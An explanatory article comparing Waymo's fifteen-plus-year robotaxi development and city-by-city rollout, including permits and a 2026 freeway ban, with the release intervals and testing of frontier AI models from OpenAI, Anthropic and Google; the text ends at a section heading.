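# Waymo's Fifteen-Year Rollout and the Pace of Frontier AI Releases

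## What is being compared, and what is the claim?

Waymo runs robotaxis, which drive themselves with no human driver in the car. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project. In September 2026 it started opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to fourteen American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

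A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The same model can write software, summarize a contract and answer a medical question. Its developer usually releases a successor within months.

Several commentators have concluded that AI companies should learn some patience from Waymo. Whether the companies could do so depends a good deal on what is meant by "Waymo's pace", a phrase people use for quite different things.

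### What counts as a release

Waymo buys vehicles from carmakers and adds cameras, radar, lidar (laser sensors that map the surroundings in three dimensions) and a computer. Its software does all of the driving, but only on the streets and at the speeds, in the weather and during the hours for which the system was built. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and Smith, 2020) notes that the software will not accept a trip that starts, ends or passes outside its permitted area. Most of what Waymo calls deployment consists of extending these limits.

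Waymo reviews and decides separately on each new software version, major hardware change, expansion to a larger area, and removal of the trained specialist from the driver's seat. Removing the specialist gets the most detailed review because the specialist was there to catch mistakes. Waymo then usually offers rides to employees first, then to a limited group from the public, and then to anyone with the app.

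In California, Waymo also needs approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles approves the area where the cars may operate without a driver, and the Public Utilities Commission approves the passenger service. For one expansion in 2025, Waymo sent the commission a new map, the department's approval letter and a revised passenger safety plan. The next expansion covered the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California down to the Mexican border. According to Waymo's later filing, the department's letter for that expansion was dated November 21, 2025. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the commission gave its approval on August 14, 2026, almost nine months later. Even then, Waymo said it would concentrate on San Diego rather than open the whole area at once, so it chose to expand more slowly than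 regulators allowed.

Developers release frontier models through an app or through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Often the model reaches customers in most of the world on the same day. A developer can widen access in steps, first to selected testers and then to paying customers, and this is a staged release in the same sense as Waymo's. But the product doesn't require it, whereas Waymo's service runs on physical streets and has to start in particular places.

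Waymo's launches resemble some AI releases in that the company keeps control of the product after launch. Waymo owns and operates its cars, and Webb and Smith argue that this makes its launches unlike an ordinary consumer product launch, since the company can spot a problem immediately and fix it or stop the cars. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has similar control and can change the model or shut off access. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, gives up that control permanently because no one can recall the copies.

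### The lesson people draw from Waymo

In January 2024 Waymo announced that it would start driving on freeways in Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) described a "phased approach" in which employees would take the first rides. The next day, Lee's Bloomberg Opinion column *Slow-and-Steady Waymo Is Winning the Self-Driving Race* (2024) presented the company's lead over its competitors as a lesson for firms rushing ahead with artificial intelligence that "a little caution can pay off."

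In the full column, which Advisor Perspectives republished, Lee compared Waymo with less careful rivals. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, beat Waymo to driverless cars in San Francisco. It later lost its permit after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along the road and the authorities determined that the company had withheld footage. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Tesla sold a driver-assistance feature under the name Autopilot and eventually had to recall more than two million cars. Waymo had refused to sell a partly automated system because its own tests had shown that drivers stop paying attention when a car does part of the work. Lee then turned to Google's contest with Microsoft and OpenAI, in which critics were again calling Google too slow, and argued that patience with powerful technology serves both the public and the company's long-term success.

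Lee makes two claims, one about safety and one about commercial success, and the evidence for them is uneven. Clear cases support the safety claim. The commercial claim relies on Cruise and Uber. Tesla does not fit it well, since by Lee's own account Elon Musk enjoyed a rising share price and plenty of publicity for years before the recall. All of the companies compared were building self-driving cars. Lee extends the argument to language models by analogy in a few lines at the end, and does not examine whether a chatbot released too early fails the way a car does.

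The Atlantic drew the contrast with chatbots more directly in October 2025, in "Move Fast and Break Nothing". The article's most widely quoted line is from Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving. He likes to tell people that "if Waymo worked as well as ChatGPT, they'd be dead". Tangermann also quoted the remark in *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It's Almost Comical*.

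Waymo's researchers have built something close to what the joke describes. Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, discussed it in March 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe's John Collison. He said that an existing model that handles images and text can be trained further to produce a path for the car instead of words. Waymo published such a system, called EMMA. It drives surprisingly well in ordinary traffic but, by Dolgov's estimate, falls orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs.

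Bryant Walker Smith's comparison is sound as a statement about reliability, but its implications for release dates are less clear. One could conclude that chatbots reach the public before they meet any standard a taxi company would accept. One could equally conclude that they don't need to meet that standard, because a person who gets a wrong answer can usually check it, while a passenger in a moving car can't. The comparison also doesn't include a number of years.

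Waymo also makes this argument itself. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, the vice president in charge of the cars' onboard software, who warned that even the largest AI models "still hallucinate" and that rivals who rely on a single such model are taking on risk. He may well be right, but Waymo has an interest in the claim, because if there is no shortcut, newer companies face the same long development process and Waymo keeps its head start.

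Waymo also gives reasons other than safety for going slowly. Aman Nalavade, who managed its growth and expansion, told Fortune (2024) that it is bad business to expand faster than supply allows and that a community needs time to trust a new service. A company short of cars would expand gradually even if its software were perfect.

### Fifteen years against a few months

People often compare Waymo's fifteen years with the few months between one AI model and the next, a ratio of sixty to one if the gap between models is three months. These are two different quantities, and separating them requires three definitions.

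*Development time* runs from the start of a project to its first service open to the public. *Rollout time* runs from that first service to wide availability. The *release interval* is the number of days between consecutive flagship models from the same developer.

Waymo took about eleven years to develop its service, from 2009 to 2020, when it opened fully driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. This figure depends on what counts as a service. Waymo (2022) dates its early rider program to 2017, and Webb and Smith report that in early 2020 the company was giving between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, only 5 to 10 percent of them driverless. If a taxi with a specialist at the wheel counts as the first service, the total is three years shorter.

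Rollout time is counted from 2020 and is still running. Fourteen cities are far from the whole country, and a city on the list may be only partly open. In October 2026, for example, Waymo said its Las Vegas service area was 24 square miles, with access still limited to some riders.

The few months in the popular comparison are the interval between releases. They measure how soon a developer replaces a product already on the market and leave out the research that preceded the first one. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, which gives a development time of just under seven years. The starting point is debatable, and counting from the company's first GPT model, in 2018, gives between four and five years. Waymo's eleven years is roughly one and a half to two and a half times as long, far from the popular comparison's ratio of sixty to one.

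Waymo also has something like a release interval, because it keeps updating the software in its cars and has moved through several generations of hardware since 2020. None of those updates took fifteen years. The big difference is in rollout time. Waymo has spent six years expanding a working service from one metropolitan area to fourteen, while a new frontier model can reach users on every continent within a day of its public release.

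### Three meanings of "Waymo's pace"

The most literal meaning is *as many years*, so an AI company would wait about as long as Waymo did before offering its systems widely. Few people, if any, seem to defend this, and Waymo's history gives it little support. Collison asked Dolgov whether the company could have had a successful product on the market in 2015, knowing what it knows now. Dolgov said no, because the necessary advances in AI and computing had not yet happened. Much of the development time was therefore research, during which Waymo had no finished driving system to hold back. An AI company that deliberately waited as long would be adopting a delay that Waymo mostly didn't choose.

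Waymo's rollout has also sped up. Dolgov recalled that the company took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to having outside riders in four cities. In early 2026, it opened four more cities in a single day. Waymo (2025) had already called removing the human driver in a new city "routine".

Another meaning is *the same kind of stages*. An AI company would copy Waymo's sequence: staff first, then a small group of outsiders, then a larger one, then everybody. The timing matters less, and the sequence can be quick. In the summer of 2026 Waymo was preparing driverless rides in San Diego and Tampa for employees only. On September 2 it began admitting members of the public who had signed up, and by October 14 anyone in either city could hail a car. A frontier model could go through similar stages in a few months without much strain on its developer. The weakness of this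 reading is that stages can become a formality. If the date of the next stage is fixed in advance and nothing learned along the way can change it, the stages add delay but very little safety.

The last of the three, *widening access only when the evidence supports it*, is the most demanding and the closest to what Waymo says it does. Webb and Smith describe a "purposeful gradualism" in which driverless operation starts small and grows as the system performs as expected. If a review does not establish readiness, the next step is delayed. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) extends the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles.

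*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, gives the fullest account of how the company approves a release. It lists twelve criteria. One compares the predicted rate of collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a benchmark drawn from human drivers. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, behavior around pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation. The specialists responsible for each method then report to a steering committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a Safety Board, and the board decides whether to approve the release.

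Besides whether to release the software, the board usually decides which new conditions to include (denser fog, for example), how quickly to spread the software across the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive in total, and how to divide those miles among cities. The cap on mileage matters because the expected harm depends on how many miles the fleet drives as well as on the chance of a crash per mile. A system with some remaining uncertainty can still go into service if it drives little enough at first. Teams then compare its record on the road with the prediction, and they can suspend all or part of the service. Favarò and colleagues add that single events have blocked a deployment or restricted one already under way.

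Outsiders can rely on this only to a limited extent, because the paper leaves out the numerical targets and everyone in the chain of approval works for Waymo. A reader can see what sort of evidence the company collects, but not how much would be enough or how often commercial plans conflicted with safety evidence. Still, the paper describes the method specifically enough for another industry to use it. The method also sets no particular speed, so a company can expand quickly once it has strong evidence, as Waymo did in 2026, but has to wait until then.

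For a frontier model, a limit on users or requests would replace the mileage cap, and permitted uses would replace permitted streets. The developer would also need to monitor the model continuously and be able to withdraw it. Companies that run models on their own servers could do all of this with existing tools. Setting a benchmark would be harder, because a model that both drafts contracts and debugs software has no single unit of exposure and no single human record for comparison. Waymo can compare its injuries per million miles with those of human drivers on similar roads.

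## How did Waymo get from a 2009 research project to fourteen cities?

Google started its self-driving project in January 2009 with the goal of having its Toyota Priuses drive ten 100-mile routes without interruption. Within months, according to the timeline on Waymo's website, the team had driven more autonomous miles than anyone before it.

Removing the human driver took much longer. Three rides by Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, show how the conditions loosened. In 2012 he sat in the driver's seat of a Prius with a trained test driver on board and a police escort. In 2014 he rode in a closed parking lot. In October 2015 he rode alone through everyday traffic in Austin, Texas, in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The car handled four-way stops, unprotected left turns and a school bus. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) calls this the world's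 first fully driverless ride on public roads and says it followed six years of work. It also expresses confidence that the technology could by then handle "even the most challenging situations."

The company kept the ride quiet for more than a year. KERA News' *Ghost Ride* (2016) reported that it told the public on December 13, 2016, the day Alphabet announced that the project would become a company called Waymo. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, wrote at the time that the team had been working for "nearly eight years", as quoted by Silicon Hills News, which fits a start in early 2009.

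In the months after Mahan's ride, the fleet drove another million miles in four states with test drivers. Ordinary people could not order a driverless ride like his for another five years. School buses illustrate why one successful ride proves so little. In January 2026, more than ten years after Mahan's ride, federal investigators opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had driven improperly near stopped school buses, also in Austin.

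### Phoenix, 2017 to 2020

In 2017 Waymo invited Phoenix-area residents to take rides and report on them. This early rider program was the company's first public trial, and a trained specialist normally sat behind the wheel. In December 2018 Waymo launched Waymo One, a service using Chrysler Pacifica hybrid minivans. The cars still had safety drivers, and the main change for passengers was that they now paid for their trips.

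Waymo's plans that year were far bigger than its service. In March 2018 it announced with Jaguar Land Rover that it would take up to 20,000 electric I-Pace cars, enough for a potential million trips a day. About two months later it agreed with Fiat Chrysler on up to 62,000 more minivans. Both figures were upper limits, not commitments, but they show that Waymo expected to grow much faster than it did. Its recall filings covered 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure*, a summary by the forecasting site FutureSearch. That is between 5 and 6 percent of the 82,000 vehicles in the two announcements. Waymo's target for the end of 2026 was a million rides a week, a seventh of the rate it had floated in 2018.

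Waymo removed its safety drivers gradually, and in early 2020 most Arizona rides still had one. In October 2020 it opened a fully driverless service in the Phoenix area to the general public. Anyone in the United States could download the app and immediately hail a car for a trip within the service area. The main hurdle in Arizona was Waymo's own readiness review.

Waymo's development took eleven years and nine months, from January 2009 to October 2020, or a little under ten years if the paid service with safety drivers counts as the endpoint.

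### San Francisco and Los Angeles, 2018 to 2024

California split the same process into separate permissions. In October 2018 Waymo became the first company allowed to test there with no driver in the car, while 60 others could test only with safety drivers. A company with the driverless permit had to notify local governments, coordinate with the police, communicate with its passengers and monitor its test vehicles at all times (Coren, 2018, *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*).

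A testing permit limits what a company can charge, and a deployment permit lifts that limit. The California DMV (2021) issued deployment permits to Waymo and its rival Cruise on September 30, 2021. Waymo still needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge fares for driverless rides. It applied on December 12, 2022, and the commission approved the application in August 2023. During those eight months, Waymo could carry passengers around San Francisco without a driver because it already had the DMV's approval for the area, but it could not charge them.

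Waymo let more people ride as it gained these permissions. In 2021 it let selected San Franciscans, whom it called trusted testers, use the service for everyday trips. In early 2022 it began giving driverless rides to employees, the testers and people from a waiting list. It opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, between five and six years after the first driverless testing permit. In Los Angeles it gave its first driverless rides to employees in 2023 and dropped the waiting list the following year.

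The popular figure of fifteen years most likely covers 2009 to 2024, the year people in two of America's best-known cities could first order a robotaxi as easily as any other taxi. It combines nearly twelve years of development with roughly the first four years of rollout. By December 2026 the total had reached almost eighteen years, of which the rollout made up six years and two months, about a third.

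### From five cities to fifteen

In October 2025 Waymo served the public in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, though passengers in Austin and Atlanta could summon a car only through Uber's app. The company had expanded from one metropolitan area to five in its first five years of driverless service, and it added ten more in the next eleven months.

In 2026 Waymo began opening cities in groups. It had started driverless operation in Miami in November 2025, and its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) said that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando would follow within weeks. Miami had public riders by early February 2026. The other four cities opened together later that month, bringing the total to ten, and Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) described this as the company's first launch in several cities at once. Nashville followed in April, and Denver, San Diego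 and Tampa brought the total to fourteen at the start of September.

Waymo's count stood at fourteen cities for about two weeks. On September 14 the company opened in Las Vegas, initially around the main strip (Chen, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*). The count at the end of 2026 is therefore fifteen.

Each opening still began with employees, then added invited riders, and then everyone. The invitation-only stage shrank most visibly. The dates in the table come from Waymo's timeline and its announcements for each city, including *From the road* (2026).

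| City | First invited public riders | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | early 2022 | 2024 | about two years |
| Orlando | February 2026 | April 15, 2026 | under two months |
| Dallas | February 2026 | August 4, 2026 | over five months |
| Houston | February 2026 | August 20, 2026 | about six months |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | October 14, 2026 | nearly eight months |
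| Nashville | April 2026 | June 25, 2026 | under three months |
| San Diego and Tampa | start of September 2026 | October 14, 2026 | six weeks |

Orlando, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio all started on the same day, but the wait for full access ranged from less than two months to nearly eight. Local conditions must have decided the dates, since a fixed schedule would probably have opened all four cities together. Those conditions may have included safety evidence, but a shortage of cars would produce the same pattern.

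Waymo prepares for months before inviting riders, a period the table leaves out. The company checks the system's driving on local streets, trains emergency crews to deal with the cars and briefs local officials, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Its cars arrived in Denver in September 2025, and Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) described the opening as the end of a year of testing. The initial service area in Denver was 60 square miles.

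Waymo's service area grew about as quickly as its list of cities. In May 2023 its Phoenix zone, at 180 square miles, was the largest that any company served with paid driverless rides. Three years later Waymo covered a total of more than 1,400 square miles, according to Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*. In late October 2026 Waymo announced plans to add nearly 250 more in five metropolitan areas over the following week, which is more than the entire Phoenix zone covered in 2023.

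Ridership rose even more steeply for a while. Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh, in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. It had passed 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) reports 15 million rides in 2025 and just over 20 million in total. Nearly three quarters of Waymo's rides up to then therefore took place in 2025, the project's seventeenth year.

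Waymo's forecasts about cities have also become more reliable. InsideEVs' *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Will Hit 12 U.S. Cities By 2026* calculated that the company's plans in November 2025 would put it in at least twelve American cities by the end of 2026, and Waymo passed that number in September 2026. It was less accurate about which cities. In February 2026 it expected to start service that year in Washington, Detroit, Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver. By late November, service had started in Las Vegas, San Diego and Denver, but not in Washington or Detroit.

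### Half a million rides, and a target of a million

The target for rides looks much harder to reach. In February 2026 Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other co-chief executive, said the company would exceed a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. Waymo was then giving about 400,000 a week, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported. It announced half a million in March, then stopped giving updates. Alphabet gave no weekly figure in its July or October results presentations, and on November 17 a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million trips each week".

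FutureSearch put the true number at between 550,000 and 700,000 in late November and called the million "highly improbable". Part of its reasoning was that Waymo's weekly driverless mileage had grown by about half since the second quarter, to six million. Mileage is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those miles carry no passengers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that Waymo's California mileage rose 18 percent from the second quarter to the third while rides fell 3 percent. Nearly 48 percent of the miles had no passenger aboard. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing new territory, but the data can't confirm either explanation.

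Even if FutureSearch's upper figure is right, Waymo would need to grow by more than 40 percent in about five weeks to meet its target.

Hubbard's figures also show that the service remains concentrated in California. Waymo gave 1.53 million rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. If the national total was within FutureSearch's range, California accounted for at least half of all rides, with only three of the fifteen metropolitan areas. Most of the newer cities must still be small operations. The number of cities is therefore a much better measure of how quickly Waymo can start a service than of how quickly it can build a large one.

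Waymo's rides in California fell from 315,000 a week in June to an average of about 288,000 in July and August, then reached a record in September. Hubbard links the dip to Waymo's cars having stopped using freeways in May.

### Barred from the freeways

Waymo also released freeway trips in stages. In January 2024, employees began taking driverless rides on Phoenix freeways. Waymo began offering freeway routes to the public on November 12, 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco area, starting with riders who had opted in to new features. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) described the launch as a first for the country. Waymo later added freeway trips in Austin and Miami.

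In May 2026 Waymo paused these trips because its cars had trouble with construction zones. A recall report it filed in June described more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed freeway work zones. Waymo resumed the trips at the end of July and gradually restored riders' access.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On November 11, one day less than a year after the first public freeway rides, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways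 After A Series Of Incidents*. TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban* noted that the order also stops driverless testing there.

Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Austin and Miami too, where the California agency has no authority. It said the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Service on ordinary streets continued. Waymo went back to testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, the stage it had left almost three years earlier. To resume driverless freeway trips in California, it must show the DMV that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The agency has given no date for a decision.

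### Was the software slow, or the permission?

The record only partly supports the view that regulatory approval, more than engineering, explains the length of Waymo's rollout. On this view, the driving system was ready long before the authorities let it operate, and its code changed about as often as other software does.

Waymo does not seem to publish how often it updates its driving software, so outsiders cannot compare its release interval with an AI developer's. Only a handful of individual fixes are public. Federal investigators announced their school-bus inquiry on January 23, 2026. By February 11, Mawakana had said that Waymo had already addressed the problem with a software release. She added that the patch was not a complete fix because every encounter with a bus is different.

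Waymo can evidently send new code to its cars quickly, since it owns them all, but writing code that solves the problem is harder. Waymo knew about the fault in construction zones, had been through a federal recall, and had more than two months off the freeways to work on it. The DMV still found a pattern of "recurrent incursions" that earlier measures had not corrected. Waymo lost the permission in November because the software had not improved enough.

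The years before 2020 don't fit the suspicion either. Waymo had a driverless testing permit in California from 2018, and Arizona was welcoming, but the company still kept specialists in most of its cars.

Regulatory approval mattered more once the system worked. The California Public Utilities Commission delayed Waymo when it spent eight months on driverless fares in 2022 and 2023. It later took nearly nine months to approve a larger California service area that included San Diego, though a faster decision might have brought service to that city only a few weeks sooner. In November 2025, CBS News reported that Waymo planned to welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026, once it had approval. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gave that approval on August 14, 2026, and the public was riding less than three weeks later. But in early July Waymo had not yet begun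 driverless trips for its own employees in San Diego, and it opened there at the same time as in Denver and Tampa, where the California commission has no authority.

California's minimum mileage is not a major obstacle for a company of Waymo's size. Rules that the DMV approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Waymo's fleet drives six million miles a week, so it covers 50,000 in about an hour and a half.

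Waymo waits longest for permission in places without settled rules. Mawakana said that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to offering paid rides within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has not regulated robotaxis. In February 2026, New York City had given Waymo a permit to test with a human operator but had no rules under which it could offer a driverless service. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported that no permit had been issued by the middle of that month. Regulation may not be the only cause, since Engadget's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* attributed the likely delay to "technical and/or regulatory" problems. Waymo announced its Toronto service in the autumn of 2026 and aims to carry its first riders there in 2028.

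## How often are frontier AI models released, and how long are they tested first?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a new flagship model about every two months since the middle of 2025. Google has taken nearly three times as long between releases. These averages depend heavily on which models one counts.

Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. Its list runs to August 13, 2026 and gives each model a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

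| Developer | Models counted | Days from each release to the next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025), GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra (November 17, 2026) | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 58 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 22, 2025), Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 (November 9, 2026) | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 12, 45, 60, 48 | 60 |
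| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (last revision, June 5, 2025), Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon (October 13, 2026) | 166, 93, 236 | 165 |

The dates after August come from announcements and press reports. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The dates for Anthropic's models are those on *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

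Anthropic has been releasing models faster lately, but OpenAI has not. Anthropic's first three gaps between releases average 86 days, and the six since then average 46. OpenAI's first five gaps average 52 days, and its last three average 69. The table leaves out Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released a few weeks before Opus 5.5, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Adding it splits the 60-day gap in two and lowers Anthropic's recent average to 40 days.

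Part of Anthropic's acceleration comes from selling two lines of top models at once, the more expensive Fable and the cheaper Opus. The 12-day gap is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 did not replace Opus 4.8. Opus models were released 70 days apart on average, and Fable 5 had two successors in 153 days, or one every 76 or 77 days. A customer who stays with one line sees a new version every ten or eleven weeks.

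Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as its first release since calling for "pacing the frontier". It released its next flagship 48 days later, about its usual interval for 2026.

Google did not plan the 236-day gap between its full-size models. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the model arrived "after months of delays". In the meantime, Google released three models from its smaller, cheaper Flash line. The third, Gemini 3.7 Flash, came out in August and scored 157 on Epoch's index, above the 155 of Google's previous full-size model. Counting the Flash models, the gaps between releases were 89, 63, 23 and 61 days.

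### Which models count

The gaps between OpenAI's releases depend on which models are counted. Excluding GPT-5.3 Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming that some people would not call a flagship, raises the median gap from 56 days to 75. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, mentions two releases between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Including them splits the last gap of 75 days into three gaps that average 25 days.

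A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is its developer's strongest. In July 2026, Sol was the strongest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. By November, the company was selling Sol as its "go-to model for everyday work", one step below Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A stricter rule would ignore names and count a model only if it scores higher than everything its developer had released before. On Epoch's list, this rule would exclude GPT-5.1, which scored slightly below GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro. It would add Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-size model that beat the larger Opus 4.1, which splits Anthropic's longest gap of 111 days into gaps of 55 and 56 days. But many of the score differences are smaller than the margin of error.

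People who count releases disagree about whether the pace is increasing. In the newsletter essay *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases by seven companies from March 2023 to July 2026. The average gap between consecutive releases across all seven companies fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. If that trend continued, a new frontier model would be released every day by about 2029.

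Segreto warns that this is largely an effect of more companies releasing models. If eight companies each release a model every month or two, the combined stream looks almost daily, though no single company comes close to that pace. But in his figures, the gap between releases at individual companies also shrinks by roughly half each year, from 116 days to 55 to 29 at Anthropic and from 103 to 52 to 35 at OpenAI.

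Anthropic did speed up, but a flagship every month is an exaggeration. Epoch's dates give the same 29-day average for the first half of 2026 only if two mid-size Sonnet models count as flagships. With Opus and Fable alone, the average is 41 days. Segreto's 55 days for 2025 matches Epoch's dates if Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest line, is counted too. At OpenAI, the four models from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol were 51 days apart on average, rather than 35. The essay also understates the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It gives 29 months, but counting from Epoch's publication date for GPT-3, May 28, 2020, the gap was more than 33.

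SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) used a narrower definition, counting new flagships and major versions but not minor updates, and found acceleration at only two of five companies. It tested a suggestion by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that companies whose AI helps build its own successor should release models faster and faster. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was releasing six a year, roughly triple its 2023 rate, and OpenAI was releasing five, more than double its 2023 rate. Google's rate had been flat until a burst that spring, DeepSeek's was steady at two a year, and Meta's was zero.

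The zero is wrong because Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and it scored higher on Epoch's index than the DeepSeek model of the same month. Segreto made the same mistake. SwiftAlerts' finding about OpenAI was reasonable in June, since the company's major models in the first half of 2025 had come 72, 48 and 113 days apart, but the later releases weaken it. SwiftAlerts concedes that Mollick's explanation is not the only possible one, because more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same curve.

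In a third count, in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz (2026) counted about 20 new models a month, with no upward trend since November 2025. He included every model from the major developers in the catalog of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Tunguz is an investor and was arguing that customers are tiring of new models, so his count is worth checking. Epoch's list has 62 models from November 2025 to the end of July 2026, or about seven a month. It includes only models with enough benchmark results for a score, which explains at least some of the difference. Epoch's monthly totals range from one in January to thirteen in April, too uneven to show whether there is a trend.

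Tunguz's most useful figure, given in a footnote, is that large improvements (three points or more on Artificial Analysis's index) came about every three and a half months. Improvements of that size are probably closer to what most people mean by a new generation of AI.

Release dates alone don't show how fast the technology is improving, because a company can split the same progress into more releases. OpenAI's score rose by 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in nearly two and a half years. It rose by almost 9 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, in less than nine months and over five releases, an average of less than two points each. Segreto points out that companies stopped saving their improvements for one big annual model, a change they can make only once.

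Progress has also become faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. The speed-up coincided with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch repeated the analysis with daily values drawn between releases and reached the same conclusion. In Epoch's later figures, the leading score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

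### How long a model stays on top

Epoch AI also measured how long each leading model kept the highest score on its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 14, 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. Seventeen models led between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Epoch counts even a tiny increase as a change of leader, and it revises old scores as new benchmarks come in. When it did this analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points. On its September list, Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 points and had held the lead for twelve weeks. If only clear differences counted, several of the leads would have lasted longer, though Epoch expects the effect to be moderate.

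OpenAI often replaced its own model, so The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* is only partly right to take the result as a sign of much fiercer competition. On the September list, an OpenAI model had the highest score on all but 23 of the 419 days from April 16, 2025 to June 9, 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on those 23. The margins were often thin, and a company that stopped releasing models for seven weeks might well lose its place, but one that kept releasing them could evidently stay in front for a long time.

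### Language models on Waymo's measures

Development time and rollout time allow a fairer comparison with Waymo than the intervals between models do.

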